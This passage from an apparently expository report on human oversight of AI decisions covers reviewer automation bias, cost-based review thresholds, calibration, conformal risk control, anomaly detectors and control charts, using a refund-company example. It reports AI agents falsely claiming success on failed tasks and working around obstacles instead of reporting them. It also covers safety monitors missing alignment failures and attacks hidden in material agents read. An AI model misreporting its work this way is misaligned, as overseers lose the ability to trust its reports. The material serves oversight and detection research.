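Willingness to correct an AI can also depend on the direction of its error. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the five answers were correct. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved 8, and others saw one, which deserved 2. The researchers told half the teachers that a colleague had proposed the mark and the other half that an AI had.

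When the mark was too harsh, teachers' final marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, and 1.6 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, this distance was 22% larger with the AI label. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an effect of the same size. Perceived competence may explain the result, since teachers who rated the grader's ability highly corrected the harsh mark less, but they gave these ratings after settling on a mark, which weakens the evidence.

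The label explains only part of the problem. When the harsh mark carried a colleague's name, teachers still left almost half of a three-point error uncorrected, even though the list made the fair mark easy to work out. Sánchez cites a similar experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. Hiding the source from reviewers would therefore probably help little.

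A wrongly refused refund is like a harsh mark. If refunds officers behave like the teachers, they will be slower to correct the AI's wrongful refusals than a colleague's, and the company's accounts will record those errors as savings. The company should measure the catch rate separately for refusals and payments.

### Two standards of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two definitions of successful oversight: the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, or they do no worse than the person would without the AI. In the first block of their study, participants scored 81% while the AI scored 90%, so human review made the outcome worse. In the other three blocks, participants beat the AI but did worse than unaided people, which meets the first definition but not the second.

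Two trials with language models found the opposite of the pattern in those later blocks. Sánchez describes one in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4. In the other, reported in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that compared each doctor's analysis with its own and commented on the differences.

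| Trial | AI alone | Person alone | Together | Better than the AI alone? | At least as good as the person alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, last block | 0% | Above 58% | 58% | Yes | No |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 92% | 74% | 76% | No | Yes |
| Everett and colleagues | 87% | 75% | 82–85% | No | Yes |

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the difference between the doctors and the AI alone was not statistically significant, so the doctors may have matched the AI.

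The remedy depends on which standard a company fails to meet. If reviewers do worse than the AI alone on some type of case, the company should consider removing them from those cases, unless the law or the need for authority requires a person. If they do worse than they would without the AI, it should consider hiding the AI's answer from them. Beating the AI also means little when the AI has broken down. In the last heart-sound block, a single correct answer would have been enough to beat it.

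Comparing reviewers with unaided people can also mislead, because unaided skill can decline. Sánchez reports a study of 19 experienced specialists in Poland who look for growths in the bowel. In the first three months after their clinics introduced AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% in the three months before. The study had no control group, so a change in patients or season could explain the drop. If their skill did decline, a review step could meet the standard simply because its reviewers had become worse at working alone. The refund company should measure its officers' unaided accuracy before the system goes into service.

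In these trials, both standards count every error equally. If a wrongful payment costs the company far more than a wrongful refusal, officers could lower overall accuracy and still save the company money. The company should compare financial losses as well as accuracy.

### What has been tried to help reviewers

Everett and colleagues also compared doctors who saw the AI's analysis at the start with doctors who wrote their own first. The doctors who wrote their own first scored 82% and the others 85%, a difference that could easily be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who saw the AI's analysis first did 8.9 points better. When the doctor went first, the AI's answer was hardly an independent second opinion, because the system had access to what the doctor had written. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48%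 of cases when the doctor went first and in 3% when the AI did.

Berger and colleagues tested a stricter arrangement by recombining existing judgments. A person and the AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person decides without seeing the AI's answer. This was 4.45 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice, but it needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the arrangement was about 12 points less accurate than ordinary advice, because the second person often made the same mistake as the AI. It therefore suits a company that wants more correct decisions overall but is a poor choice for one that employs reviewers mainly to catch the AI's errors.

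The doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken a course on evaluating AI output, but wrong advice still misled them. As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped without solving the problem. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that specific warnings reduced the influence of a biased AI in experiments on a simulated diagnostic task. The diseases were fictitious, however, so the result is weak evidence of how warnings would affect experienced staff who have worked with a system for months.

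In the car-price experiment, written explanations raised participants' acceptance of correct AI answers from 70% to 75%. Participants caught 40% of wrong answers without explanations and 38% with them, a difference within the range of chance. Some participants also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the car's specifications, which lowered the catch rate from 42% to 36%. People took agreement between the two verdicts as confirmation, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right.

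With both features on the screen, final accuracy rose from 62% to 67%, but the catch rate fell from 44% to 35%. Participants had become more willing to accept an AI that was usually right. A company that tracked only accuracy would have concluded that oversight had improved. Berger and colleagues likewise found no consistent gain in people's ability to tell good advice from bad across 16 sets of conditions with explanations.

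**Confidence displays.** The most encouraging result comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 doctors trained in AI and six cases, three of them with seriously flawed AI advice. One group saw the AI's overall accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation, both based on ratings from three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors who saw only the recommendations (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9 points).

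The traffic light gave doctors a signal about the particular case in front of them, which general training could not do. The trial does not separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure, and a gain in reasoning scores does not show how often doctors caught wrong outputs. The light could also mislead reviewers if the checking models share the first model's mistake. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, people abandoned correct answers more than 10% of the time when two AI systems agreed on a wrong one. Before the refund company shows its officers a green light, it should find out how often its checking models approve a wrong refund.

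## Setting a confidence threshold

A company that knows how often its reviewers catch errors can work out the confidence score below which a review is worth its cost. C. K. Chow solved the basic version of this problem in 1970 for pattern-recognition machines that can either classify a case or decline to. Engineers call declining the reject option, and Chow's rule gives the confidence level below which it costs less than classifying.

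### From Chow's rule to an imperfect reviewer

As before, $p$ is the chance that the output is right, $L$ the cost of an error and $r$ the cost of a review. If the system acts alone, the average loss is $(1-p)L$. If it hands the case to a person who always decides correctly, the company pays only $r$. Handing over is cheaper when

$$(1-p)\,L > r \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

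At the refund company, an error costs 200 euros and a review costs 4, so the threshold is 98%. As *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out, the decision depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls. If a review costs a fifth as much as an error, the machine should classify every case above 80%, whether its probability of being right is 88% or 96%. Scores therefore need to be most accurate near the threshold.

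The person in this calculation never makes a mistake. Some recent work keeps that assumption, including *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), which leaves imperfect reviewers to later research. The condition for a worthwhile review given earlier already allows for them, through the catch rate $c$, the share $w$ of correct decisions overturned and the cost $M$ of each. Solving it for $p$ gives

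$$p < \frac{cL - r}{cL + wM}$$

If reviewers never overturn a correct decision, $w$ is zero and the threshold becomes $1 - r/(cL)$:

| Catch rate | Escalate below | Average loss the company accepts at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98% | 4 euros |
| 60% | 96.7% | 6.67 euros |
| 50% | 96% | 8 euros |
| 13.6% | about 85% | 29 euros |

The threshold falls when the reviewer is weaker because each review saves less but costs the same. A request scored at 90% confidence carries an average loss of 20 euros, and reviewing it costs 4 euros. A perfect reviewer would save the full 20 euros, but one who catches 13.6% of errors would save an average of 2.72 euros, which is less than the review costs.

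The threshold drops further if reviewers also overturn correct decisions. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of errors and each wrongly overturned decision also costs 200 euros. If they overturn 1% of correct decisions, the threshold drops from 96.7% to 95%, and if they overturn 10%, it drops to 83%. The car buyers in the earlier experiment caught 39% of wrong answers and rejected 28% of right ones. Reviewers who performed like them would be worth consulting only when the AI's confidence is below 55%.

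Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, simulated reviewers of different quality. Their AI system used weather and river-flow data to judge whether the Columbia River was above 18°C that day, a temperature that can harm salmon. Missing a warm day cost 100 units, a false alarm cost 3 and a review cost 1. Without review, the system was right on 92.7% of days.

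With reviewers who were right 70% of the time, a policy that assumed perfect review escalated 44.0% of days and cost 1.99 units a day. A policy that allowed for the reviewers' mistakes escalated 36.8% and cost 1.56, but its final accuracy was 84.2%, well below what the system achieved alone. Reviewers had to be right about 93% of the time before escalation improved accuracy. The lowest-cost option with weak reviewers was a fully automatic policy that treated a day as warm on slight suspicion, which cost 0.60 units. An organisation whose worst errors are all in one direction should compare its reviewers with a similarly cautious automatic policy.

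### When errors are grave

A low threshold means that the company's reviewers add little, and the cases above it are no safer than before. This matters most when a single error is very expensive. For example, if a mistake in deleting order records would cost 500,000 euros, the formula gives a review threshold of 99.99% even with a catch rate of 13.6%, because a review costs so little by comparison. But at a score of 99%, a review only reduces the average loss from 5,000 euros to 4,320 euros.

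The formula compares review with no review but leaves out the option of barring the system from performing the action. For deletions, the company should either raise the catch rate or move the action to the "never" group. With a catch rate of 90%, the remaining average loss would be 500 euros, which the company can weigh against the benefit of automating deletions.

### One threshold or several

The 200 euros is an average, and refunds vary widely. With a catch rate of 60%, the threshold is 85% for a 45-euro blender and 99.5% for a 1,400-euro laptop. Instead of keeping a long list of thresholds, the company can multiply the chance of error by the amount at stake and escalate when the result exceeds $r/c$, or 6.67 euros. A blender claim scored 95% comes to 2.25 euros and goes through, while a laptop claim scored 99% comes to 14 euros and goes to a person. For a refused claim, the amount at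 stake should be what the customer would lose.

The direction of the error can matter even more than the amount. With perfect reviewers and the river costs above, Yu and colleagues' rule escalates a day the system calls safe if the chance of error exceeds 1%, but escalates a day it calls too warm only if that chance exceeds 33%.

Lonkar (2026) makes a similar point about software that reads invoices and bank statements in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*. A wrong letter in a paragraph of text does little harm, but reading 1,250.00 as 12,500.00 or losing a minus sign can cause a wrong payment. A single error rate counts these mistakes equally. Lonkar also distinguishes a missing confidence score from a score of zero and requires a policy for missing scores. The refund company's rule should escalate any request that arrives without a score, since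 a software fault could otherwise let requests through unchecked.

### Checking calibration

All of these thresholds assume calibrated scores. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) states that Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are exact, which never happens in practice. To find out how far off its scores are, a company needs a random sample of past cases for which it knows the right answer. It sorts them into bands by score and compares the average score in each band with the share that were right. The refund company might find this in 1,000 requests:

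| Score | Requests | Average score | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% or more | 875 | 99.7% | 99.1% |
| 97% to 99% | 65 | 98.0% | 89.2% |
| Below 97% | 60 | 78.0% | 75.0% |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap between score and accuracy, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{score}_b\bigr|$$

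Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in band $b$ and $n$ is the total. The refund company's average is 1.3 percentage points, but the middle band, right next to the threshold, is off by almost 9 points. At a score of 98%, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors appears to save 2.40 euros, so the rule skips the review. At the true accuracy of 89%, the review would save about 13 euros. The company should therefore check the bands around its threshold before the average.

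The correct labels for the sample have to come from a more reliable method than an ordinary review. If the people labelling it miss 40% of the errors, as the company's reviewers do, the system will seem more accurate than it is. The company could use delivery records, returned parcels that staff have opened, or two people who label each case separately. This takes longer than 4 minutes a case, which is one reason to label a sample instead of everything.

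If the scores are inaccurate, the company can recalibrate them by fitting a curve that converts each raw score into the accuracy seen in labelled cases. When Yu and colleagues deliberately made a system overconfident, a model trained on its past errors cut the cost from 1.48 to 0.57 units a day. For the original system, whose scores were already good, the same model raised the cost from 0.42 to 0.57. The model used six kinds of warning sign, including disagreement between models and distance from the training data. Across 12 other systems, these signs gave no reliable advantage over recalibrating the confidence score alone.

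Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each type of output, which *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposes for cases where the estimated probabilities contain errors. The refund company could set one threshold for payments and another for refusals.

### How far to trust a language model's confidence

A company can get a confidence score from a language model in several ways. It can have the model write a percentage in its answer, read the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or ask the same question several times and count how often the answers agree. Each method gives a number between 0 and 100%, but none is calibrated by default.

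Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested six openly available models on tasks such as finding names in text and answering factual questions, and found that they were most overconfident on the tasks they most often got wrong. Average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while error rates ranged from 3% for filling in structured records to 80% for one set of factual questions. The confidence scores were computed from the models' output, not stated in words.

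These models are well behind the current best, but newer systems built specifically to return probabilities show the same unevenness. In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) tested several of them on six datasets. The average gap between score and accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna was 10 percentage points when it judged whether prompts were harmful and 34 points when it judged whether scientific papers were relevant. For Jev, a Typesafe AI model advertised as well calibrated, the gap ranged from 3 to 29 points. A supplier's calibration figure is therefore weak evidence of how well calibrated a model will be on a task the supplier did not test.

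A threshold also needs scores that separate right decisions from wrong ones, which calibration does not guarantee. A system that is right on 97% of refund requests and gives every request a score of 97% is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its good decisions from its bad ones. Researchers measure separation with the AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In Kotte's tests, scores based on word probabilities reached only 0.49 to 0.62 on seven of the eight datasets. Agreement between repeated answers did better, at 0.60 to 0.82, but it required ten extra answers per question.

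Messoudi and Mansar found a case in which the better-calibrated model was less useful. On a task of filtering out irrelevant documents, extra training widened a small model's average calibration gap from 5 to 16 points but raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.81. With the error limit at 15%, the method described below found no usable threshold for the model before the extra training, but afterward the model could discard half of the irrelevant documents.

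### Systems that decide for themselves when to ask

An AI agent may show no confidence score and instead stop to ask a question when it appears to need help. These questions are useful because they may reveal a problem that no written trigger covers, such as two customer messages that contradict each other. But the threshold for asking is hidden inside the model, so the company cannot set it to a known value, and a model update may shift it without anyone noticing.

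Agents may also try to work around an obstacle instead of reporting it, as in Anthropic's case of the failed upload. Suppose the refund system asks for help on 200 refund requests a day, and 60 of those would have gone wrong. Its questions are informative, since 30% of them concern a real error. But 240 errors remain among the 9,800 refund requests on which it does not ask, an error rate of 2.4% compared with 3% overall, so the fact that it did not ask is almost worthless as evidence that a decision is sound.

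A company should therefore treat a request for help as an additional trigger and keep the others. It can also identify many obstacles from outside the model. The refund software can detect when a photo fails to load, an order number matches nothing, or the system has tried the same step three times, so the rule can escalate these cases whether or not the agent mentions them.

Before deployment, the company can remove the order record from 50 test requests and count how often the system asks. Even if it asks all 50 times, it could fail to ask in up to about 6% of such cases, at 95% confidence.

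### A threshold with a guaranteed error rate

The cost rule works when the company can put a price on errors. Sometimes the company must meet an error limit instead, such as a contract term that allows no more than 1% of automated refunds to be wrong. In selective prediction, a system answers only when it is confident enough, and researchers have developed ways to choose its threshold from labelled cases so that errors stay within a set limit. Many of these methods are called conformal risk control, and they do not require calibrated scores.

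The company first has to decide whether to limit the total harm from automated cases or the average harm per automated case. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) distinguishes the two. If the refund company automated 1,000 of its 10,000 requests and got 80 of them wrong, those errors would be 0.8% of all requests but 8% of the automated ones. A limit on the total suits a company with a fixed budget for losses, but a limit on the average better protects customers whose requests the system handles. The following method limits the average.

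Messoudi and Mansar use a procedure called Learn Then Test. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, it works like this:

1. Freeze the system and its scores, and draw a random sample of labelled cases that nobody has used to train or tune them.
2. Before looking at the sample, write down a list of candidate thresholds from the strictest to the loosest.
3. At the first threshold, count the cases that the system would handle alone, $n$, and the errors among them, $k$.
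4. Calculate the highest error rate that is still plausible given these counts.
5. If it is no higher than 1%, accept the threshold and move to the next one. At the first failure, stop and use the last threshold that passed.

The calculation in the fourth step is the Clopper–Pearson upper bound. It is the error rate $U$ at which a sample of $n$ cases would contain $k$ or fewer errors only 5% of the time:

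$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, U^{i}\,(1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

The refund company might get these results from 2,000 labelled requests:

| Threshold | Automated | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 2 | 0.20% | 0.63% | Pass |
| 99.5% | 1,500 | 8 | 0.53% | 0.96% | Pass |
| 99% | 1,750 | 15 | 0.86% | 1.32% | Fail, so stop |

The company uses 99.5%. The next threshold fails even though its observed error rate is below 1%, because a system with a true rate of 1.3% could plausibly produce 15 errors in 1,750 cases.

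Stopping at the first failure keeps the confidence at 95%. If the company tried twenty thresholds and picked the loosest one that passed, it would have up to twenty chances to accept a bad threshold by luck. With a fixed order, it can accept a bad threshold only if the first bad one on the list passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The error rate among automated cases can go up or down as the threshold loosens, since each new case may be right or wrong, so one good result can be a fluke. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example in which an earlier method breaks its error limit by taking the loosest threshold that looks acceptable.

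Messoudi and Mansar compared three ways to choose a threshold, with error-rate limits between 5% and 50%. Their systems fell back on a cautious action, such as blocking a message, rather than asking a person. When they assumed the scores were accurate, the error rate on new data exceeded the limit in 42% of settings, once by 73 percentage points. When they picked the threshold that looked best on labelled data, without a safety margin, it exceeded the limit in 51.7% of settings, though usually by a small amount. With the step-by-step test, run at 90% confidence, it exceeded the limit in 7.8%.

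However, the test often found no acceptable threshold. At a limit of 5%, it found one for only 10 of the 47 combinations of model and dataset.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, offer a less cautious method whose guarantee holds only as the sample becomes very large. With an error limit of 15%, the accepted answers were wrong 14.3% of the time on one dataset and 13.8% on another. The system answered 46% and 59% of the questions, about 6 and 7 percentage points more than a method with a stricter safety margin. This may suit a company that has many labelled cases and can tolerate slightly exceeding its limit.

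### How many labelled cases the guarantee needs

For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, the number of automated cases in the sample must be at least:

| Errors found | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 5 | about 1,050 |

If the sample contains no errors, the exact form of the earlier $3/n$ rule gives the number of cases needed: $n \ge \ln(0.05)/\ln(1-\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is the limit on the error rate. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 cases with no errors. Five errors in 1,050 cases is an observed rate of about 0.5%, so to meet a 1% limit with a sample of this size, a system's observed error rate must be about half the limit. If an accurate label takes 15 minutes, 1,050 labels take about 260 hours.

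The escalated cases are a further cost. In the refund example, a threshold of 99.5% would send a quarter of all requests to a person. That is 2,500 a day, or 167 hours of review. Kotte gives a formula for the least that any method could escalate. If the system's overall error rate is $\mu$, the share of cases it must hold back is at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}$$

The formula describes the best case, in which every escalated decision is wrong. With 3% errors and a limit of 1%, the refund company would have to escalate at least 2% of requests, or just over 200 a day. The other 2,300 escalations are needed because the scores separate right decisions from wrong ones imperfectly and because a small sample requires a margin. For the factual questions that the models got wrong 80% of the time, a 10% limit would mean holding back at least 78% of answers. A company can calculate this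 minimum before it labels enough cases for the full procedure, and it may decide to improve the system first.

The guarantee covers only the cases that the system handles alone, so any errors that reviewers approve are additional. If the 2,500 escalated requests include 260 wrong decisions and reviewers catch 60% of them, they will approve the other 104. That is more than twice the 40 errors estimated from the sample for the automated requests.

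### Where the guarantee fails

**Changed conditions.** The calculation assumes that future cases come from the same mix as the sample. In 16 tests, Kotte set the threshold on one dataset and applied it to another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14. A method that adjusted the threshold as results came in did no better, because the models made errors on at least 40% of the new cases and the limit could be met only by escalating a large share of them. A monitor that was given the right answer for every case, including those it held back, kept to the limit in all 16 tests, but few companies get that information.

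The scores may not reveal such a change. When Yu and colleagues applied their river system to ten other measuring stations, it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days, yet the confidence threshold escalated only 8% to 36% of them.

Small changes inside the company can have a similar effect. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, changed a model's instructions to make it reason step by step. With the old threshold, the share of its answers that were wrong rose from 7% to 20%. A new threshold brought that share back to 7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions, compared with 87% under the original instructions. The refund company should repeat the procedure after every change of model or instructions. Changes from outside the company need a separate trigger, which the next section describes.

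An overall error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Suppose 300 of 9,400 automated refunds are for furniture, and 27 of those are wrong. If the other 9,100 contain 48 errors, the overall rate is 0.8% and the company meets its limit, even though the rate for furniture refunds is 9%.

Salem and colleagues measured what happens when the proportion of hard questions grows. They set a single threshold, with a 10% limit on the error rate, using science questions split equally among easy, medium and hard. They then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. For one small model, Qwen3-4B, the error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, the error rate never exceeded the limit in 500 trials.

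The first version of this test used the model's own confidence to define hard questions, which could have exaggerated the effect. When Salem and colleagues used a different model to judge difficulty, the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials, compared with 2% for separate thresholds. Separate thresholds helped less with Gemma-3-4B, whose scores were poor at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. In the first version of the test, they exceeded the limit in 11% of that model's trials, compared with 15% for the single threshold.

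Guaranteeing the limit for every group takes more data. Salem and colleagues divide the permitted 5% chance of failure by the number of groups. With five groups, each has to pass at 99% confidence. For a 1% limit, that takes 459 cases without an error per group, or 2,295 in all. Their full method tries the threshold for the most specific group first and falls back on a broader group if necessary. When the mix of questions stayed the same, this method cut the share that Qwen3-4B answered from 85% to 48%. The refund company should probably reserve group thresholds for a few groups where it has reason to expect trouble, such as wrongful refusals or expensive product types.

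The binomial formula assumes that cases are independent. Lonkar warns that invoices from one supplier are not necessarily independent, and the forty blender claims are really one event. If a sample includes none of the fraud rings active that month, the company may certify a threshold that can fail because of a single ring. Sampling across many weeks and counting linked claims as one case both help.

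Salem and colleagues found that random labelling mistakes made the threshold stricter. With 10% of the labels flipped, Qwen3-4B answered only 8.5% of the questions. A stricter threshold wastes reviewers' time but does not endanger customers. Labelling mistakes that favour the system are more dangerous. If the people labelling the refund sample accepted 40% of its wrong decisions as right, the 8 errors counted at the 99.5% threshold would really be about 13, and the threshold would fail.

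## Setting triggers for unusual cases and for a system that is getting worse

A confidence threshold lets a strange request through if the system gives it a high score, and the threshold can become too loose when conditions change. The refund company needs two more triggers. A case trigger escalates a single request when it differs from the usual ones. A system trigger calls for a person to examine the whole system when its error rate or inputs change. The company needs both because one odd claim among 10,000 will barely move a daily average, and if the error rate doubles from 1% to 2%, each wrong decision may look as ordinary as before.

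### Why a system can be confident about an unfamiliar case

A confidence score compares the possible answers and does not measure how familiar the case is. Suppose a model has learned from claims for household goods whether to pay or refuse, and the company starts selling concert tickets. For household goods, a missing return parcel was a strong sign of a bad claim. A ticket claim comes with no returned parcel, and the model can still only pay or refuse, so it may refuse the claim with 99% confidence.

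Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that this problem is built into a common type of neural network. A ReLU network is made of many straight-line pieces, and far enough from the training data only one piece applies. If $x$ is an input and $t$ stretches it away from the data, the network's raw scores for the possible answers become

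$$f(tx) = t\,Vx + a$$

where $V$ and $a$ are fixed. The gap $g$ between the top two scores therefore almost always keeps growing with $t$. With two possible answers, the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, so a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%. The stranger the input, the higher the confidence.

The proof does not directly apply to language models, which have a different structure. But the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that large models also make confident mistakes on rare cases, changed subject matter and hostile inputs.

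### Detectors for single cases

**Distance from known data.** The company can turn each past case into a list of numbers, often taken from inside a model, and record their average $\mu$ and the way they vary together, $\Sigma$. The Mahalanobis distance of a new case $x$ is

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(x-\mu)}$$

A deviation counts for more in a quantity that seldom varies.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested this on language models. They trained their own monitors on data that left out seven kinds of bad behaviour, so these would be new to the monitors. They set the limits so that 1% of ordinary safe conversations raised an alert. A safety classifier alone caught 39% of the new failures. Adding the distance and perplexity raised this to 46%. Perplexity measures how poorly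 a language model predicts the words in a text. It is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few odd words barely change it. The combination still caught fewer than 1% of conversations in which an assistant claimed that a failed or nonexistent tool had worked.

Unfamiliar cases are often harmless. With the distance added, the classifier flagged 98% of safe conversations translated into Swahili. After the researchers added 20 Swahili examples to the reference data, that fell to 7.6%, and the classifier caught as many failures as before. The refund company can likewise add examples from a new product range to its reference data. A person should first confirm that these cases are harmless, or a new kind of fraud could become part of what counts as normal.

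In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied AI agents that serve airline and shop customers. They measured how far the model's internal state at each step was from its state in successful runs. A failed run looked more unusual than a successful one 79% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Transcript length alone gave 64%, and an AI model asked to judge whether the run had failed did no better than chance. A company that rents its model usually cannot read these internal states, and measuring distance from the text alone gave only 55%.

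**Disagreement between models.** Several models may give different answers when a case is unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues found that a group of five safety classifiers caught 37% of the new failures, slightly less than one classifier alone. The five had learned from the same data and gave almost the same outputs. The refund company would probably learn more by comparing models that use different evidence, such as the customer's message and the delivery record.

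**Rule and consistency checks.** Software can compare two records that should agree. In an EDPS example, a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with what the applicant declared. The refund company can check every message that says "your refund is on its way" against its payment ledger.

That check is useful because agents often report success after they have failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 runs by customer-service agents built on eight families of models. The agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline runs and 48% of failed retail runs. A simple detector trained on word patterns found 72% of these false claims when it flagged a tenth of all runs, though half of its flags were wrong. The best AI judge found 13% at the same flag rate. Even judges that had the full task specification did badly, because they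 treated confident closing language as evidence of success. For high-stakes work, Advani recommends checking the agent's claims directly against the state of the system.

Such checks can be very accurate for the faults they cover. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes a check that compares an agent's approved actions with what it did. In 27,000 runs, the check raised no false alarms and caught every deliberate fault, including approved actions that silently did nothing or went to the wrong target. Software that included this check stopped 76% of a wider range of attacks. Broader rules can catch more but may interrupt too much harmless work. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites monitors that catch most attacks but fire on 29.3% of harmless runs. At the refund company, that rate would mean nearly 3,000 false alarms and 195 hours of review a day.

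**Unusual sequences of actions.** An agent's steps can each look normal while their order does not, for example when it changes a customer's bank details, pays a refund and then changes the details back. *Skynet* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that maps which steps depend on which, learns 150 typical patterns from normal runs and flags any run that is far from all of them. It caught 89% of 808 faulty or attacked runs and flagged 0.89% of normal ones. In a separate comparison, replacing the 150 patterns with a single one cut the share caught from 95% to 66%, so a company with many kinds of routine work should not use one average pattern to represent them all.

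The detector caught only 74% of attacks hidden in material the agent read, because these attacks left the sequence of steps looking much like normal work. The normal and faulty runs also came from different collections, so some of the detector's success may come from telling the collections apart rather than detecting faults.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by inserting faults into good runs, for example by adding pointless loops or removing a tool the agent needed. The trained detector missed 18% of the faulty runs, while general-purpose models without this training missed at least 30%. The detector also wrongly flagged about one normal run in six.

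### Why most alerts are false

Suppose that 10 of the refund company's 10,000 daily requests are truly abnormal. A detector that finds 90% of them and wrongly flags 2% of the rest produces 9 true alerts and about 200 false ones, so only 4% of its alerts are real. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of cases that are abnormal, $R$ the share of these that the detector finds and $F$ the share of normal cases that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

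$$\frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}$$

Published results can look much better because test sets contain so many failures. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, 99% of alerts were real, but faulty runs outnumbered normal ones. With 10 abnormal cases in 10,000, the same detection rates would give the following results:

| Detector | Abnormal cases found | Normal cases flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
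|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 90% | 2% | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 89% | 0.89% | 9 | 89 | 9% |
| Liu and colleagues | 82% | about 17% | 8 | about 1,700 | 0.5% |
| Naagarajan and Streif | about 63% | 10% | 6 | 999 | 0.6% |

A trigger can save money even if only 4% of its alerts are real. Reviewing 209 alerts takes 14 hours and costs 836 euros. If reviewers catch 60% of the 9 abnormal cases and each would have cost 200 euros, the company avoids 1,080 euros in losses, for a net saving of 244 euros. That saving disappears if reviewers also overturn two of the 200 correct decisions. False alarms also add to alert fatigue.

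The company can reduce reviewers' workload before anyone sees an alert. Software can check each flagged claim against the delivery record and release those that match. It can also group linked claims, so the forty blender claims reach one reviewer as a single alert. For the alerts that remain, Naagarajan and Streif suggest using the detector's score to decide which ones people review first.

### A control chart for the whole system

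Reviewers may not notice that a system is getting worse, as the doctors in the heart-sound experiment showed. A control chart makes the comparison for them. Factories have long used these charts to tell a real change in quality from ordinary daily variation. For the decisions that the refund system makes alone, the chart works like this:

1. Each day, draw 200 of these decisions at random and have auditors establish which were wrong, using better evidence than an ordinary review.
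2. Work out the normal error rate $p$ from earlier audits. Here it is 1%, or two errors a day.
3. Calculate an upper limit that chance alone would rarely exceed.
4. Raise an alarm on any day when the error rate is above the limit.

University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart* gives the standard limit for a sample of $n$ cases:

$$p + 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.01 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.01 \times 0.99}{200}} \approx 3.1\%$$

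This comes to 6.2 errors, so the alarm sounds at seven or more. While the error rate stays at 1%, the chance of seven or more errors in a day is about 0.4%, and the company can expect a false alarm every 233 days on average. If the rate doubles to 2%, the daily chance of an alarm is only 11%. Detection then takes about nine days on average, with a one-in-ten chance of taking more than 20.

If the system settles 9,400 requests a day on its own, a rise of one percentage point in its error rate means 94 more errors a day. Over the nine-day delay, those errors would cost the company roughly 170,000 euros.

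### Detecting a change sooner

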